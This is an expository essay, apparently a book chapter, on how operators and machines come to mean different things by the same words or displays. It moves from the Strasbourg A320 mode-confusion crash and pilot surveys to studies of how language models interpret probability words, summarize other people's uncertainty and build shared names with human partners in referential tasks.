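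The guidance did not line the aircraft up with the runway. Both pilots were busy correcting its sideways position when the captain started the descent, at the right distance from the airport. The autopilot settled into a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain extended the airbrakes because the aircraft was going too fast, apparently without asking why. About twelve seconds later, he said they would have to watch that it didn't descend. An automatic voice announced "two hundred", the height in feet above the ground, one second before the aircraft hit the mountain.

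The angle and the rate are related by

descent rate = ground speed × tan(descent angle)

One knot is about 101.3 feet per minute. The investigators' figure of 800 feet per minute therefore corresponds to a ground speed of about 137 knots:

137 × 101.3 × tan 3.3° ≈ 800 feet per minute

The aircraft was flying faster than that. At 170 knots, the ground speed that the investigators used in one of their own calculations, an angle of 3.3 degrees needs about 990 feet per minute. A rate of 3,300 feet per minute at that speed gives an angle of

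arctan(3,300 / (170 × 101.3)) ≈ 10.8°

This agrees with the angle of about 11 degrees at which the aircraft struck the mountain. It had descended from 5,000 feet to 2,620 feet in just under a minute. At a steady 800 feet per minute, it would have lost less than 800 feet in that time and been about 1,600 feet above the point of impact.

No recorder had stored the selected mode or the number in the window, so the investigators inferred them by simulating the descent in each mode and comparing the results with the flight data. The autopilot begins to ease off as the aircraft nears its target. In the simulations, this happened at 2,250 feet per minute in vertical speed mode and at 1,965 in angle mode. The flight data showed about 2,250. Angle mode could not reproduce the recorded rate of descent even at its steepest setting, 9.9 degrees. The investigators concluded that the autopilot was "almost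 certainly" in vertical speed mode.

The investigators were less sure how "33" came to be in the window. They rated two explanations as "quite probable". In one, the captain believed he was in angle mode and set 3.3 degrees. He had either forgotten to change modes or pressed an identical button nearby that switched the altitude reading to metres. In the other, he knew he was in vertical speed mode but mechanically dialled the digits from his briefing. They considered an equipment fault very improbable but could not rule it out. The FAA at one point describes the crew's error as "highly probable", which is stronger than the French wording.

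Only the first explanation is a full semantic mismatch, in which the captain read the digits as an angle and the autopilot flew them as a rate. In the second, he remembered a number but forgot its units. The shared format for angles and rates made both errors easy to make and hard to notice.

The pilots had nearly a minute to notice the result. The needle showing vertical speed stopped at 2,000 feet per minute, and higher rates appeared as two amber digits. The main flight display did not show the rate or angle that the crew had selected. Its guidance bars were centred, which pilots normally take to mean that all is well, but they were centred because the aircraft was exactly following the autopilot commands that were causing the problem.

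The Ministry of Transport and Tourism recommended displaying the value in unambiguous units and repeating it on the main flight display. Later versions of the window add two zeros, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appears as "-3300", and the FAA describes a main display that also shows the selected rate or angle. Simulator experiments are needed to test whether these changes work, because the accident can't show that.

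### How pilots lose track of modes

The first explanation of the Strasbourg crash is mode confusion, in which an operator believes that a machine is in one mode when it is in another. Acting on that belief is a mode error. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats mode error as a joint breakdown of person and system, since it requires a person who loses track of the mode and a system that responds to the same input differently in different modes.

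The best-known research on the problem is by Nadine Sarter and David Woods. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), they surveyed pilots of the Boeing 737-300 about its flight management system, the computer that plans and flies the route. An earlier survey had found that the Boeing 757's automation still surprised about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the aircraft. Sarter and Woods got similar ratings but also asked the pilots to describe the surprises.

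In one report, air traffic control told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They complied but did not change the cruising altitude stored in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the crew worked out why, they were late, and the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. The pilots took "cruising altitude" to mean the height they were flying at, but the computer used the number they had typed in earlier.

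Pilots filed 38 reports about the logic of this automatic vertical navigation. Another 28 concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. For example, if a climb or descent took the airspeed out of its target range, the autopilot could switch from holding a vertical speed to a different mode, and the rate of climb or descent might then change sharply. A pilot may have selected and checked the right mode and still be wrong a minute later about which mode was active. Six reports concerned an approach mode that would not disengage. In one, a controller told the crew to stop descending and turn left. The crew tried two other modes, but neither would engage, so they switched off all the automatic flight systems.

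In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*, Sarter and Woods explain that a pilot with more modes has to know more about how each one works, choose between them, and keep track of which is active and what it is doing. If designers add modes without supporting this extra work, they create new ways to fail. Barshi, citing research from 1989 to 2024, writes that aviation still struggles with the supervisory role.

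Only 135 of the 887 pilots surveyed at one airline replied, or about 15%. Pilots with a surprise to report were probably more likely to answer, so the counts show what kinds of surprise occur but are a poor measure of how often. The survey is still evidence against the idea that mode confusion affects only beginners. The Strasbourg captain had 162 hours on the A320 and his co-pilot 61, whereas the pilots who answered Sarter and Woods averaged 944 hours on the 737-300. A second study, of crews training in a simulator, helped to explain why experienced pilots were still surprised. Pilots became proficient in standard operations, but gaps remained in their understanding of how the system worked, and these mattered in less common situations.

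### Rival explanations and missing rates

Inexperience still probably mattered at Strasbourg. The investigators cited an estimate that pilots need about 800 hours to form a clear idea of what they do and don't know about an aircraft of this generation. The two pilots had never flown together before that day and spoke little. They left out most of the standard spoken checks, including a comparison of height with distance that would have exposed the error. The late change of plan and the awkward turn gave them a lot to do at once. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism lists all of this among the causes and says it could not demonstrate a direct link between the cockpit layout and the accident. Flight International reported that a court later acquitted the former Airbus chief engineer of charges relating to the aircraft's design.

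These explanations are mostly compatible with the ambiguous display having contributed to the error. Workload may have led the captain to only glance at the window, and its format may have made a glance insufficient. *Perspectives on Human Error* warns that investigators tend to stop looking for causes once they find an individual to blame, but they could just as easily stop once they find a badly designed window.

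The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft is too close to terrain. The investigators calculated that one would have sounded about 18 seconds before impact. Pilots take an average of 5 to 6 seconds to react, and the autopilot would have needed 7 seconds to stop the descent, so there was probably time to avoid the crash. The investigators cautioned that crews sometimes dismiss such alarms, particularly after many false ones. But in two similar incidents, this alarm alerted the crews to the wrong descent mode, so it can save an aircraft even when nobody on board has yet worked out what "33" means.

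Those two incidents became known because someone reported them. The investigators found that pilots made this type of error fairly often in training and usually corrected it quickly. From reports of cases that lasted longer, they estimated a rate of about one per 100,000 flying hours. The equipment fault they could not rule out had occurred about one-tenth as often, which supports their ranking of the explanations. But they warned that reporting always underestimates how often something happens. The Three Mile Island investigation gives no comparable figure for misread command lights.

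Hindsight is harder to correct for. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer's warning looks decisive now, but his colleagues did not know which of their problems would lead to an accident. An investigator with months to study the Strasbourg data could see that vertical speed was the only number that mattered. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism acknowledges that its understanding may differ substantially from people's understanding at the time. Accident reports are therefore poor evidence about which misreadings designers should fix first.

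### What drivers take a name to permit

Most drivers get no training in the automation they buy, and its name may be the first thing they learn about it. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers about five systems that can steer and control speed but require the driver to keep watching the road. The drivers heard the systems' names but not their makers. Of those asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's name, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. For each of the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPilot Assist", the figure was 33% or lower. Six percent thought napping would be all right while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

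The drivers were given only a name, so the survey is fairly direct evidence that names affect expectations. Some of the difference may be due to Tesla's publicity, since many people would have recognized "Autopilot" without being told the maker. The survey also can't show how owners behave after months of warnings and experience, or whether the name has caused any crashes. Airline pilots know that an autopilot needs constant supervision, so the word may be a reasonable description to them but mislead a car buyer.

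Since 2023, California has prohibited carmakers from giving a driver-assistance system a name that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car can drive itself. In December 2025, in a case brought under the state's advertising rules, the Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading. Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences to make and sell cars in the state by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing there in February 2026.

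## Measured differences between human and model meanings

Differences in the meaning of probability words, such as "likely" and "possible", are easier to measure than the difference between a driver's and an engineer's idea of "Autopilot". A researcher can ask people and language models what percentage each probability word stands for and compare the answers. Operators depend on these words because a model that writes "the fault is probably in the pump" seldom adds how probable that is.

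### What percentage is "likely"?

People roughly agree on what most probability words mean, but they disagree widely about a few. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces survey figures in which the median answer for "likely" was 70%, with a spread of about 11 points, and the median for "unlikely" was 20%, with a spread of 15. "Possible" is much vaguer. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which it stood for anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Interpretations also depend on the situation. People take "possible" deafness to be more probable than "possible" insomnia, even when the two conditions are equally common.

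Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 11 expressions of probability to 19 language models, ranging from small ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model replied with a single number from 0 to 100, ten times for each expression. The researchers compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed almost exactly with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

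The models also gave somewhat higher figures for most of the other words. People's figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, a difference of about five points per word. This is less than the usual difference between two people, but because the shift is in one direction, it doesn't cancel out across many readers as differences between people partly do.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used words for probabilities consistently. They gave it a probability, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word represented. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original on average, while Llama 3 8B's were off by nearly 28. Four of the 19 models, including GPT-5.4 nano, a small version of a leading model, did worse than a program that always answered 50, which would be off by 25 points on average.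 An operator probably learns little from the words these four models choose for probabilities.

Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but didn't remove the upward shift, and it sometimes caused new mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B once put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing. All these results come from testing isolated words with one set of instructions, so they may not apply to a word in a status report.

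### Defining a word and using it

A model could define "likely" as 75% and still use it for answers that are right only half the time. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how models use such expressions. They first compiled a table of what 115 expressions mean to people. They then had models express uncertainty in their answers to test questions, and fitted a value to each expression to best predict which answers were correct.

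For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, "very likely" had a value of 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people, and "likely" had a value of 0, compared with 0.655. These are the most striking gaps in this literature, but the GPT-4o values didn't come from asking it what the words mean. They are also hard to read as accuracy, because a value of 0 would mean that everything GPT-4o called likely was wrong, which is hard to believe. All 11 GPT-4o values that Duan and colleagues list are multiples of 1/31, and they run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. This suggests that they are ranks stretched to fill the scale, in which case they can't be compared with percentages.

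A more solid result comes from school mathematics problems. When hedges were read with their human values, a randomly chosen right answer from GPT-4o had more confident wording than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. With fitted values, the figure rose to about 60%. This was the worst of the eight combinations of model and question set that Duan and colleagues tried, and the human values did better than chance in the other seven. An operator who reads a model's hedges as she would a colleague's will usually get some information from them, but she can't tell in advance which tasks are the exceptions.

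### When the model disagrees with the speaker

Operators also use models to summarize what other people have written. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can report somebody else's uncertainty without mixing in its own view. The researchers showed 94 people and 10 models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thinks rain is.

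The models did well when nobody could know whether the statement was true. Belem and colleagues scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same one. Always giving the most common answer would score 27.6%. Gemini scored 25.4% and GPT-4 scored 24.4%, while the average person scored 17.6%. Seven of the ten models beat the average person, largely because people's answers varied while the models' answers stayed close to the most common one. Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues had already found in *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* (2024) that GPT-4's estimates differed from people's no more than people's differed from each other's.

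Belem and colleagues then used trivia statements, half of them true and half false. Sonia's certainty should not depend on whether she is right, so the same word should get the same number in both cases. The six best models gave numbers that were 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible" the difference was 49.5 points. People showed the same tendency, but much more weakly. On 400 more statements taken from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed a gap of about 6 to 17 points.

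The effect also appears in ordinary writing. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought a claim "probable". One claim was that human activity drives climate change, and the other was that early vaccination increases the chances of autism. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" the climate claim, but that the study suggests a "possible link" between early vaccination and autism.

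The second headline is closer to the truth about vaccines, but it misreports what the scientists in the passage believed. Suppose a night-shift engineer writes that it is possible a valve has stuck, and a model that has seen only normal readings summarizes the note for the morning operator. If the model behaves like those in the experiment, it will state the warning more weakly than the engineer did, and the operator will assume the weaker wording is the engineer's. Belem and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

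### One word, two decisions

A difference of a few percentage points can change a decision. Suppose the drone operator has photographed the cracked weld, and a language model reports that it is "likely to last until the next port". Repairing the weld now costs $25,000, and a failure at sea would cost $100,000, so the repair is worth paying for if the chance of failure is above 25%.

She reads "likely" as 70%, the human median. That leaves a 30% chance of failure and an expected loss of $30,000, so she orders the repair. If the model uses "likely" to mean 80%, its estimate implies an expected loss of only $20,000, and she should have waited.

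Suppose the model instead reports that the weld is "unlikely to fail". She reads this as a 20% chance, expects to lose $20,000, and waits. If the model means 30%, the expected loss is $30,000 and she should have ordered the repair. In both cases the model means a percentage 10 points higher than she assumes, but the first wording makes her too cautious and the second makes her too relaxed. Petridis and colleagues warn about the second case in particular, because a safety system that calls a fault "improbable" may reassure its operator more than its estimate justifies.

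The 10-point difference is invented, and about twice the average that Petridis and colleagues' figures imply. If the repair cost $50,000, the difference would also do no harm, because she would wait under every reading. Such a mismatch changes the decision only when the break-even point lies between the two readings.

Having the model print a percentage would remove this ambiguity, but Ulmer and colleagues point out that people treat round numbers as approximate and that a machine's figure can suggest precision it doesn't have. The percentage also has to match how often the model is right.

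### What readers think a model knows

Before a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each of the four options, a measure of confidence that it doesn't normally show. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares these probabilities with the confidence that readers get from the model's written explanation. In the experiments, 301 participants saw a question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

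Steyvers and colleagues examined the calibration and discrimination of these estimates. Ratings are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers that someone rates at 80% are right. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A person who gives 55% to every answer from a model that is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 80 models, likewise reports that good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination.

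The models' hidden probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.60 for PaLM 2 and 0.59 for GPT-4o. They also generally overestimated how often the models were right, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, so readers used to a better record would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain the readers' lower scores as easily, because the models' probabilities contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations left out.

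In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and the length of the explanations. Readers responded sensibly to "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". They also gave higher ratings to longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

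The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's hidden confidence. In those cases, readers were better calibrated and better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than readers of the ordinary explanations. This is good evidence that matched wording would help, although no participant used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

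Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why ordinary explanations sound too sure, though the experiments can't distinguish between them. One is that companies train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. The other is that once a model has selected an answer, it may produce whatever text best fits that answer.

### Comparing concepts

Most words don't correspond to a percentage. For these, researchers usually compare people's and models' judgements of similarity. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that belongs least with the other two. A vision model turns each picture into a long list of numbers. Researchers find the two most similar lists and count the third picture as the model's choice. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time.

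Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected such judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. Some showed very different things, some showed closely related things from one category, and some had two pictures from one category and one from outside it. They then retrained several vision models to make their judgements more like people's. The table shows how often the models chose the same picture as most people.

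| Type of triplet | Models before | Models after | One person against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very different things** | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| **Close relatives** | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| **One from outside the category** | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before retraining, the models were good at telling which picture was outside a category but poor at judging how categories relate. One model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Correct labels could hide this problem until the model grouped an animal it had not been trained on with vegetables.

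Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one large model until it predicted human choices on an existing set of odd-one-out judgements. They used this "teacher" to generate a huge number of artificial judgements about other photographs, with estimates of how uncertain people would be about each. They then trained the other models to reproduce the teacher's judgements. Afterwards, the models placed lizards closer to other animals. They also became unsure about the same triplets that took people longest to answer. For the broad comparisons, this had hardly been true before.

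Retraining also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons on a test where models had to learn each category from a single example. Learning language does not seem to be a substitute for retraining, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handles both text and images, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision models did before they were retrained.

When the things being compared were very different, the retrained models agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. The same happened with probability words, for a similar reason. The majority's choice leaves out individual quirks, and Muttenthaler and colleagues trained the models on a smoothed version of human judgement. Their task also ignores context, whereas someone studying camouflage might group a lizard with a leaf.

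### Whose meaning counts as human?

People differ even about the meanings of common nouns, though these comparisons treat "the human meaning" as one thing. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked people how similar various things were and which features they had. They then grouped the participants by their patterns of answers and estimated that the whole population holds at least 10 to 30 measurably different versions of each common noun's meaning.

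If a word had k equally common versions, two people picked at random would share one with probability 1/k. That is 10% for 10 versions and about 3% for 30. The true figure is higher if a few versions dominate, since the general formula is

P(two people share a version) = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

where each p is the share of people who hold that version. With one version held by 60% of people and the rest spread thinly, the probability is at least 36%.

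Marti and colleagues also found that most participants didn't notice this variation and wrongly assumed that other people shared their meanings. An operator is therefore likely to assume, wrongly, that both colleagues and machines share her meanings, though a colleague can at least ask her what she meant.

This limits what engineers can achieve by aligning a model with people in general. A model that matches the majority's meaning will not match that of anyone who holds a less common one, possibly including the operator. The operators of one plant may also share a meaning that is rare elsewhere, and a model that has learned the plant's usage would be better aligned with them than one that matches the national average.

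### Teaching concepts across the gap

Some researchers have tried to carry concepts between machines and people by teaching models new words. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) extends Hewitt and colleagues' proposal to do this. The researchers trained a new word on examples of a behaviour, then asked the model questions about it, such as what kinds of responses the word describes. One new word stood for incorrect answers, and the model's description of it mentioned giving them. Some questions produced no useful answer, so the researchers had another model, Gemini, summarise the replies to all of them.

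A model's description of a word may sound right without matching the word's effect on the model. To test this, the researchers replaced the new word with its description and checked whether the model still behaved the same way. They also found what they call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that seem unrelated to a concept but have a similar effect on the model. An operator who happened to use one in a prompt would change the model's behaviour without knowing why. The new words worked well for controlling the model, and were more effective than showing it a few examples when the researchers wanted several qualities in the same answer.

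However, people had chosen the concepts, such as short answers or wrong answers. The experiment shows that a model can learn a person's concept and describe it, which is easier than explaining a concept that no person has.

In the AlphaZero study that Hewitt and colleagues cite, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether four grandmasters could learn concepts from the chess program. To find these concepts, they searched the program's internal numbers for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They kept the patterns that another version of the program could learn from examples and that seemed to go beyond what human games contain. The grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then tried a fresh set. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last round than in the first.

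The players had only examples of the concepts, with no words for them. They were among the best players in the world. Some of their improvement may have come from practice, since no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. A grandmaster who finds the right move may also be following a human idea that leads to the same move, an ambiguity like the one Quine's linguist faces.

### Matching the average

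The human average for "possible" can be misleading. Petridis and colleagues note that people split into two groups, one placing the word near 0 and the other near 50. If everyone answered exactly 0 or 50, the average of 37 would mean that about a quarter of people chose 0 and three-quarters chose 50. A model that answered 37 would then match the average but no individual's answer. The models averaged about 51, which is the largest gap from a human average in the study but close to the larger group's answer.

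An operator needs the model to agree with her about the case at hand, and she can't tell from either figure whether it does. The same applies to pictures, where a model that matches the majority on 69% of triplets may still disagree with her about the object she sent the drone to find.

Matching a model's wording to its confidence may not improve people's decisions. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answers after seeing the model's. When the wording matched the model's confidence, they could tell more easily which of its answers were doubtful, but their own answers were no more accurate. They usually didn't know enough about the subject to find a better answer. Experts might have benefited more, as might people who could look things up or pass doubtful questions to someone else.

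Differences in meaning can also be harmless, as with the two people who picture a red apple and a green one. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without agreeing on their concepts, so two inspectors could fall into different groups in a study like Marti and colleagues' and still work well together.

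## Experiments on conversation between people and AI partners

People can often work around differences in their concepts by talking. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s by giving pairs of people objects without obvious names, such as abstract figures. One partner describes an object and the other has to pick it out. Over several rounds, a long description usually shrinks to a short name that both accept, such as "the ice skater". Researchers have recently used language models as one or both partners.

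### A puzzle with two half-views

Poelitz and colleagues designed a puzzle task in which a Helper sees a target pattern of four tiles and a Worker sees the 24 tiles available, many of which look alike. The Helper has to describe each tile without knowing which others the Worker could confuse it with, except in half the sessions, where the Helper also sees the Worker's board. The same target tiles return in four successive puzzles, so a pair that agrees on names early can use fewer words later. Forty people each played with GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker.

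Poelitz and colleagues didn't test pairs of people, so they compared their human-AI pairs with human pairs in older studies. As in those studies, pairs solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the board, and human Helpers who could see it used fewer words as the session went on. But the human-AI pairs didn't become more accurate with practice. They differed more from human pairs when the board was hidden. Human pairs normally talk more then, to make up for what they can't see. The human-AI pairs used about as many words as when the board was visible, and they asked fewer clarifying questions and made fewer corrections.

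GPT-4.1 may have discouraged them. When one person playing the Worker placed a tile and asked "is that right?", the model replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next tile.

People adapted their names for the tiles more than GPT-4.1 did. They shortened their descriptions to phrases like "the checkerboard", while GPT-4.1 kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". GPT-4.1 also mentioned the identification numbers that its software needed for moving tiles, and some human Helpers adopted these, writing instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". The numbers are precise, but people have to remember them or ask for a list.

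### Human pairs, AI pairs and mixed pairs

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies and mixed pairs. Partners took turns describing ten abstract figures, each of which came up five times. Human pairs improved from 81% correct to 93%, and their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. GPT-5 pairs improved from 56% to 99%, but still used 56 words per description at the end. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%.

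This resembles the lantern game, in which the sexton and Revere each follow a consistent code. The human pairs used analogies such as "the ice skater" in about 68% of their descriptions, while the AI pairs used them in 5% and relied much more on geometry. Either method works when both partners use it.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short analogies. Its messages became as brief as a person's, and its partners could no longer reliably tell that it was an AI. The mixed pairs became slightly more accurate but remained well behind the human pairs. Message length and style therefore explain only part of the gap. Jones and colleagues suspect that people and models see different resemblances in the same figure. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

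*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of baskets and let partners converse freely. The 32 human pairs improved their accuracy from 80% to over 90% in four rounds. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and then fell by about 15 percentage points per round. Some people tried asking questions and then gave up.

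Part of that fall had little to do with meaning, because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Zeng and colleagues had also turned off the model's extended reasoning to keep its replies quick. With this setting, the accuracy of pairs of GPT-5.2 also fell, from 92% to 77%, but it stayed between 83% and 100% in a handful of runs with reasoning turned on. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the model performs without extended reasoning than of what it can do.

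Older models have trouble even with copies of themselves. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) tested pairs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on four cooperative puzzles. When one copy had to describe a sequence of four abstract symbols to the other, the pair succeeded in only 34% of conversations. In failed conversations, one copy often ignored feedback, for example by resubmitting a sequence already marked wrong. Instructions to check assumptions and respond to feedback raised success across the four puzzles from 60.5% to 70.5%. PARLEY can't show whether newer models still fail, but GPT-5's 99% on a similar task suggests that two copies of a recent model can agree on what they are referring to, so the harder case is now a model paired with a person.

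### Imitating agreement

A partner who repeats your words may not have understood them, and the basket transcripts contain many examples. Human matchers confirmed a choice with "got it" or "done", whereas GPT-5.2 typically repeated the whole description. Sometimes GPT-5.2 still chose the wrong basket after a director had answered its question and the problem seemed solved.

Short shared names can also be misleading. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, gave pairs of GPT-5.5 models one of two prompts. Pairs asked to be informative but concise used about 710 words per round, with only a modest decrease over time. Pairs told explicitly to shorten their descriptions from round to round used about three-quarters fewer words and settled on labels such as "tall cylinder", with 97.5% accuracy in the last round.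 When people settle on such a label, it is evidence that they have come to see the object the same way, but here it mainly showed that the models could follow an instruction to be brief. The prompts also differed in other ways, including the output format, so the instruction to shorten may not account for the whole difference.

The puzzle task largely avoids this problem because Poelitz and colleagues score what the partners build, which doesn't require deciding whether the model holds beliefs about its partner. A Worker fails if it repeats "the pink spiral" perfectly but then places the wrong pink spiral.

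A pair can succeed at a joint task without shared understanding. Two copies of one model can succeed because they started with the same habits, and a Helper who can see the board can correct mistakes without agreeing on any words. Pairing the model with a person rules out the first explanation, and hiding the board from the Helper rules out the second. The problem with "hold" remains, because a pair can succeed on every tile they happen to discuss and still mean different things by "spiral". To detect this, the task has to include look-alike tiles that fit one meaning but not the other.

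### Doubts the model keeps to itself

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, returned to the recorded puzzles in which the Helper couldn't see the board. They wanted to know whether a model has any usable sign that it may have picked the wrong tile. In a separate request that didn't affect its choice, they asked the model how probable it was that the Helper meant each of the 24 tiles. They call the answer the model's elicited belief, and measure how spread out it is by its entropy,

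H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₂₄ ln p₂₄)

where each p is the probability given to one tile. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain, 0.69 if it is evenly divided between two tiles, and 3.18 if it considers all 24 equally likely.

GPT-4.1 placed the right tile 53% of the time. Its elicited belief gave the tiles it placed an average probability of 55%, which is about right. The probabilities it used internally when writing the tile's number averaged 97%, which is far too confident. However, the elicited belief was only slightly better than the internal probabilities at telling right placements from wrong ones, with discrimination scores of 0.65 and 0.64 respectively (0.5 is chance).

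The belief did change when instructions were vague. As Poelitz and colleagues replaced full descriptions with less informative ones, ending with "Place the next piece", errors rose from 0% to 77%. Entropy rose from 1.29 to 2.77, roughly as if an even choice among four tiles had become one among sixteen.

The model's uncertainty responded much less to similar tiles. When the researchers added them to the board but kept the instruction the same, errors rose from 19% to 50% and entropy hardly changed. The model often became nearly as confident in a similar but wrong tile as it had been in the right one, and seldom spread its confidence across the similar tiles. Its own uncertainty estimate would therefore give an operator almost no warning of this kind of semantic mismatch.

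Poelitz and colleagues also replayed the recorded turns to three models and counted clarifying questions. GPT-4.1 asked one on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7%, and GPT-5.5, the newest, on 6.2%. GPT-5 asked on 22% of turns where the original Worker had chosen wrongly and 11% of turns where it had chosen correctly. When the researchers described the tiles in text instead of showing pictures, GPT-5 asked more questions, but the difference between the two kinds of turn nearly disappeared. Each replay covers a single decision, so it can't show whether the Helper's answer would have led to the right tile.

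### Hedges written with the answer key

The second half of the study tested what would help the Helper. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded conversations from the Helper's side. For each of the Worker's messages, participants judged whether the tile was right and chose whether to carry on or step in, for instance by asking the Worker to undo the move. Each participant saw one of five versions.

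| Version | What the participant saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Default** | The Worker's original message | 79% | 78% |
| **Described** | The message plus an exact description of the tile placed | 79% | 57% |
| **Hedged** | The description, plus an expression of doubt on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| **Self-hedged** | The description, plus the same doubt wherever the model's entropy was high | 60% | 50% |
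| **Visible board** | The original message and the Worker's board | 65% | 30% |

With the default message, people accepted wrong placements as readily as right ones. The Worker often repeated the Helper's words, which is the same weak evidence that HOLDING gave the drone operator. An exact description raised the rate of correct rejection from 22% to 43% because the Helper could compare it with the target. It did not make people more suspicious of right placements.

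Adding hedges raised correct rejection to 64%, close to the 70% that people achieved when they could see the board. The researchers knew which placements were wrong and hedged only those, so all 36 hedged placements were errors. On these placements, acceptance fell from 59% with the description alone to 34%. No working system could hedge this way, because it would need to know the right answer already, and would then be able to place the right tile.

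People who saw these hedges also accepted fewer of the wrong placements described without a hedge, 37% compared with 51%. Perhaps the occasional hedges made them read every description more carefully.

For the self-hedged version, Poelitz and colleagues placed hedges without the answer key, adding one whenever the entropy of GPT-4.1's elicited belief exceeded 1.34. This threshold made hedges about as common as errors in the full set of recordings. Of the 42 placements hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong. But about 64% of all placements in these early puzzles were wrong, so the elicited belief was little better than chance at telling right placements from wrong ones.

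The misplaced hedges misled people. They accepted 87% of the 13 right placements when there was no hedge, but only 49% when there was one. They also accepted slightly more of the unhedged errors than the hedged ones, 62% compared with 56%, as if the lack of a hedge were reassuring.

Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. People were worse at telling right placements from wrong ones with these hedges than with the description alone, but the difference was not significant. A safer conclusion is that the model's own hedges added nothing useful to the description. By a rough calculation from the table, people chose correctly about two-thirds of the time with the researchers' hedges and just over half the time with the model's. Someone who rejected every placement would have been right 64% of the time.

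Participants judged recordings, and their choices had no consequences, so people in a live task might behave differently. Participants also rated how smoothly the conversation went, and they caught the fewest mistakes in the version they rated smoothest. The default version scored 4.1 out of 5 and the hedged version 3.3.

### Who asks and who repairs

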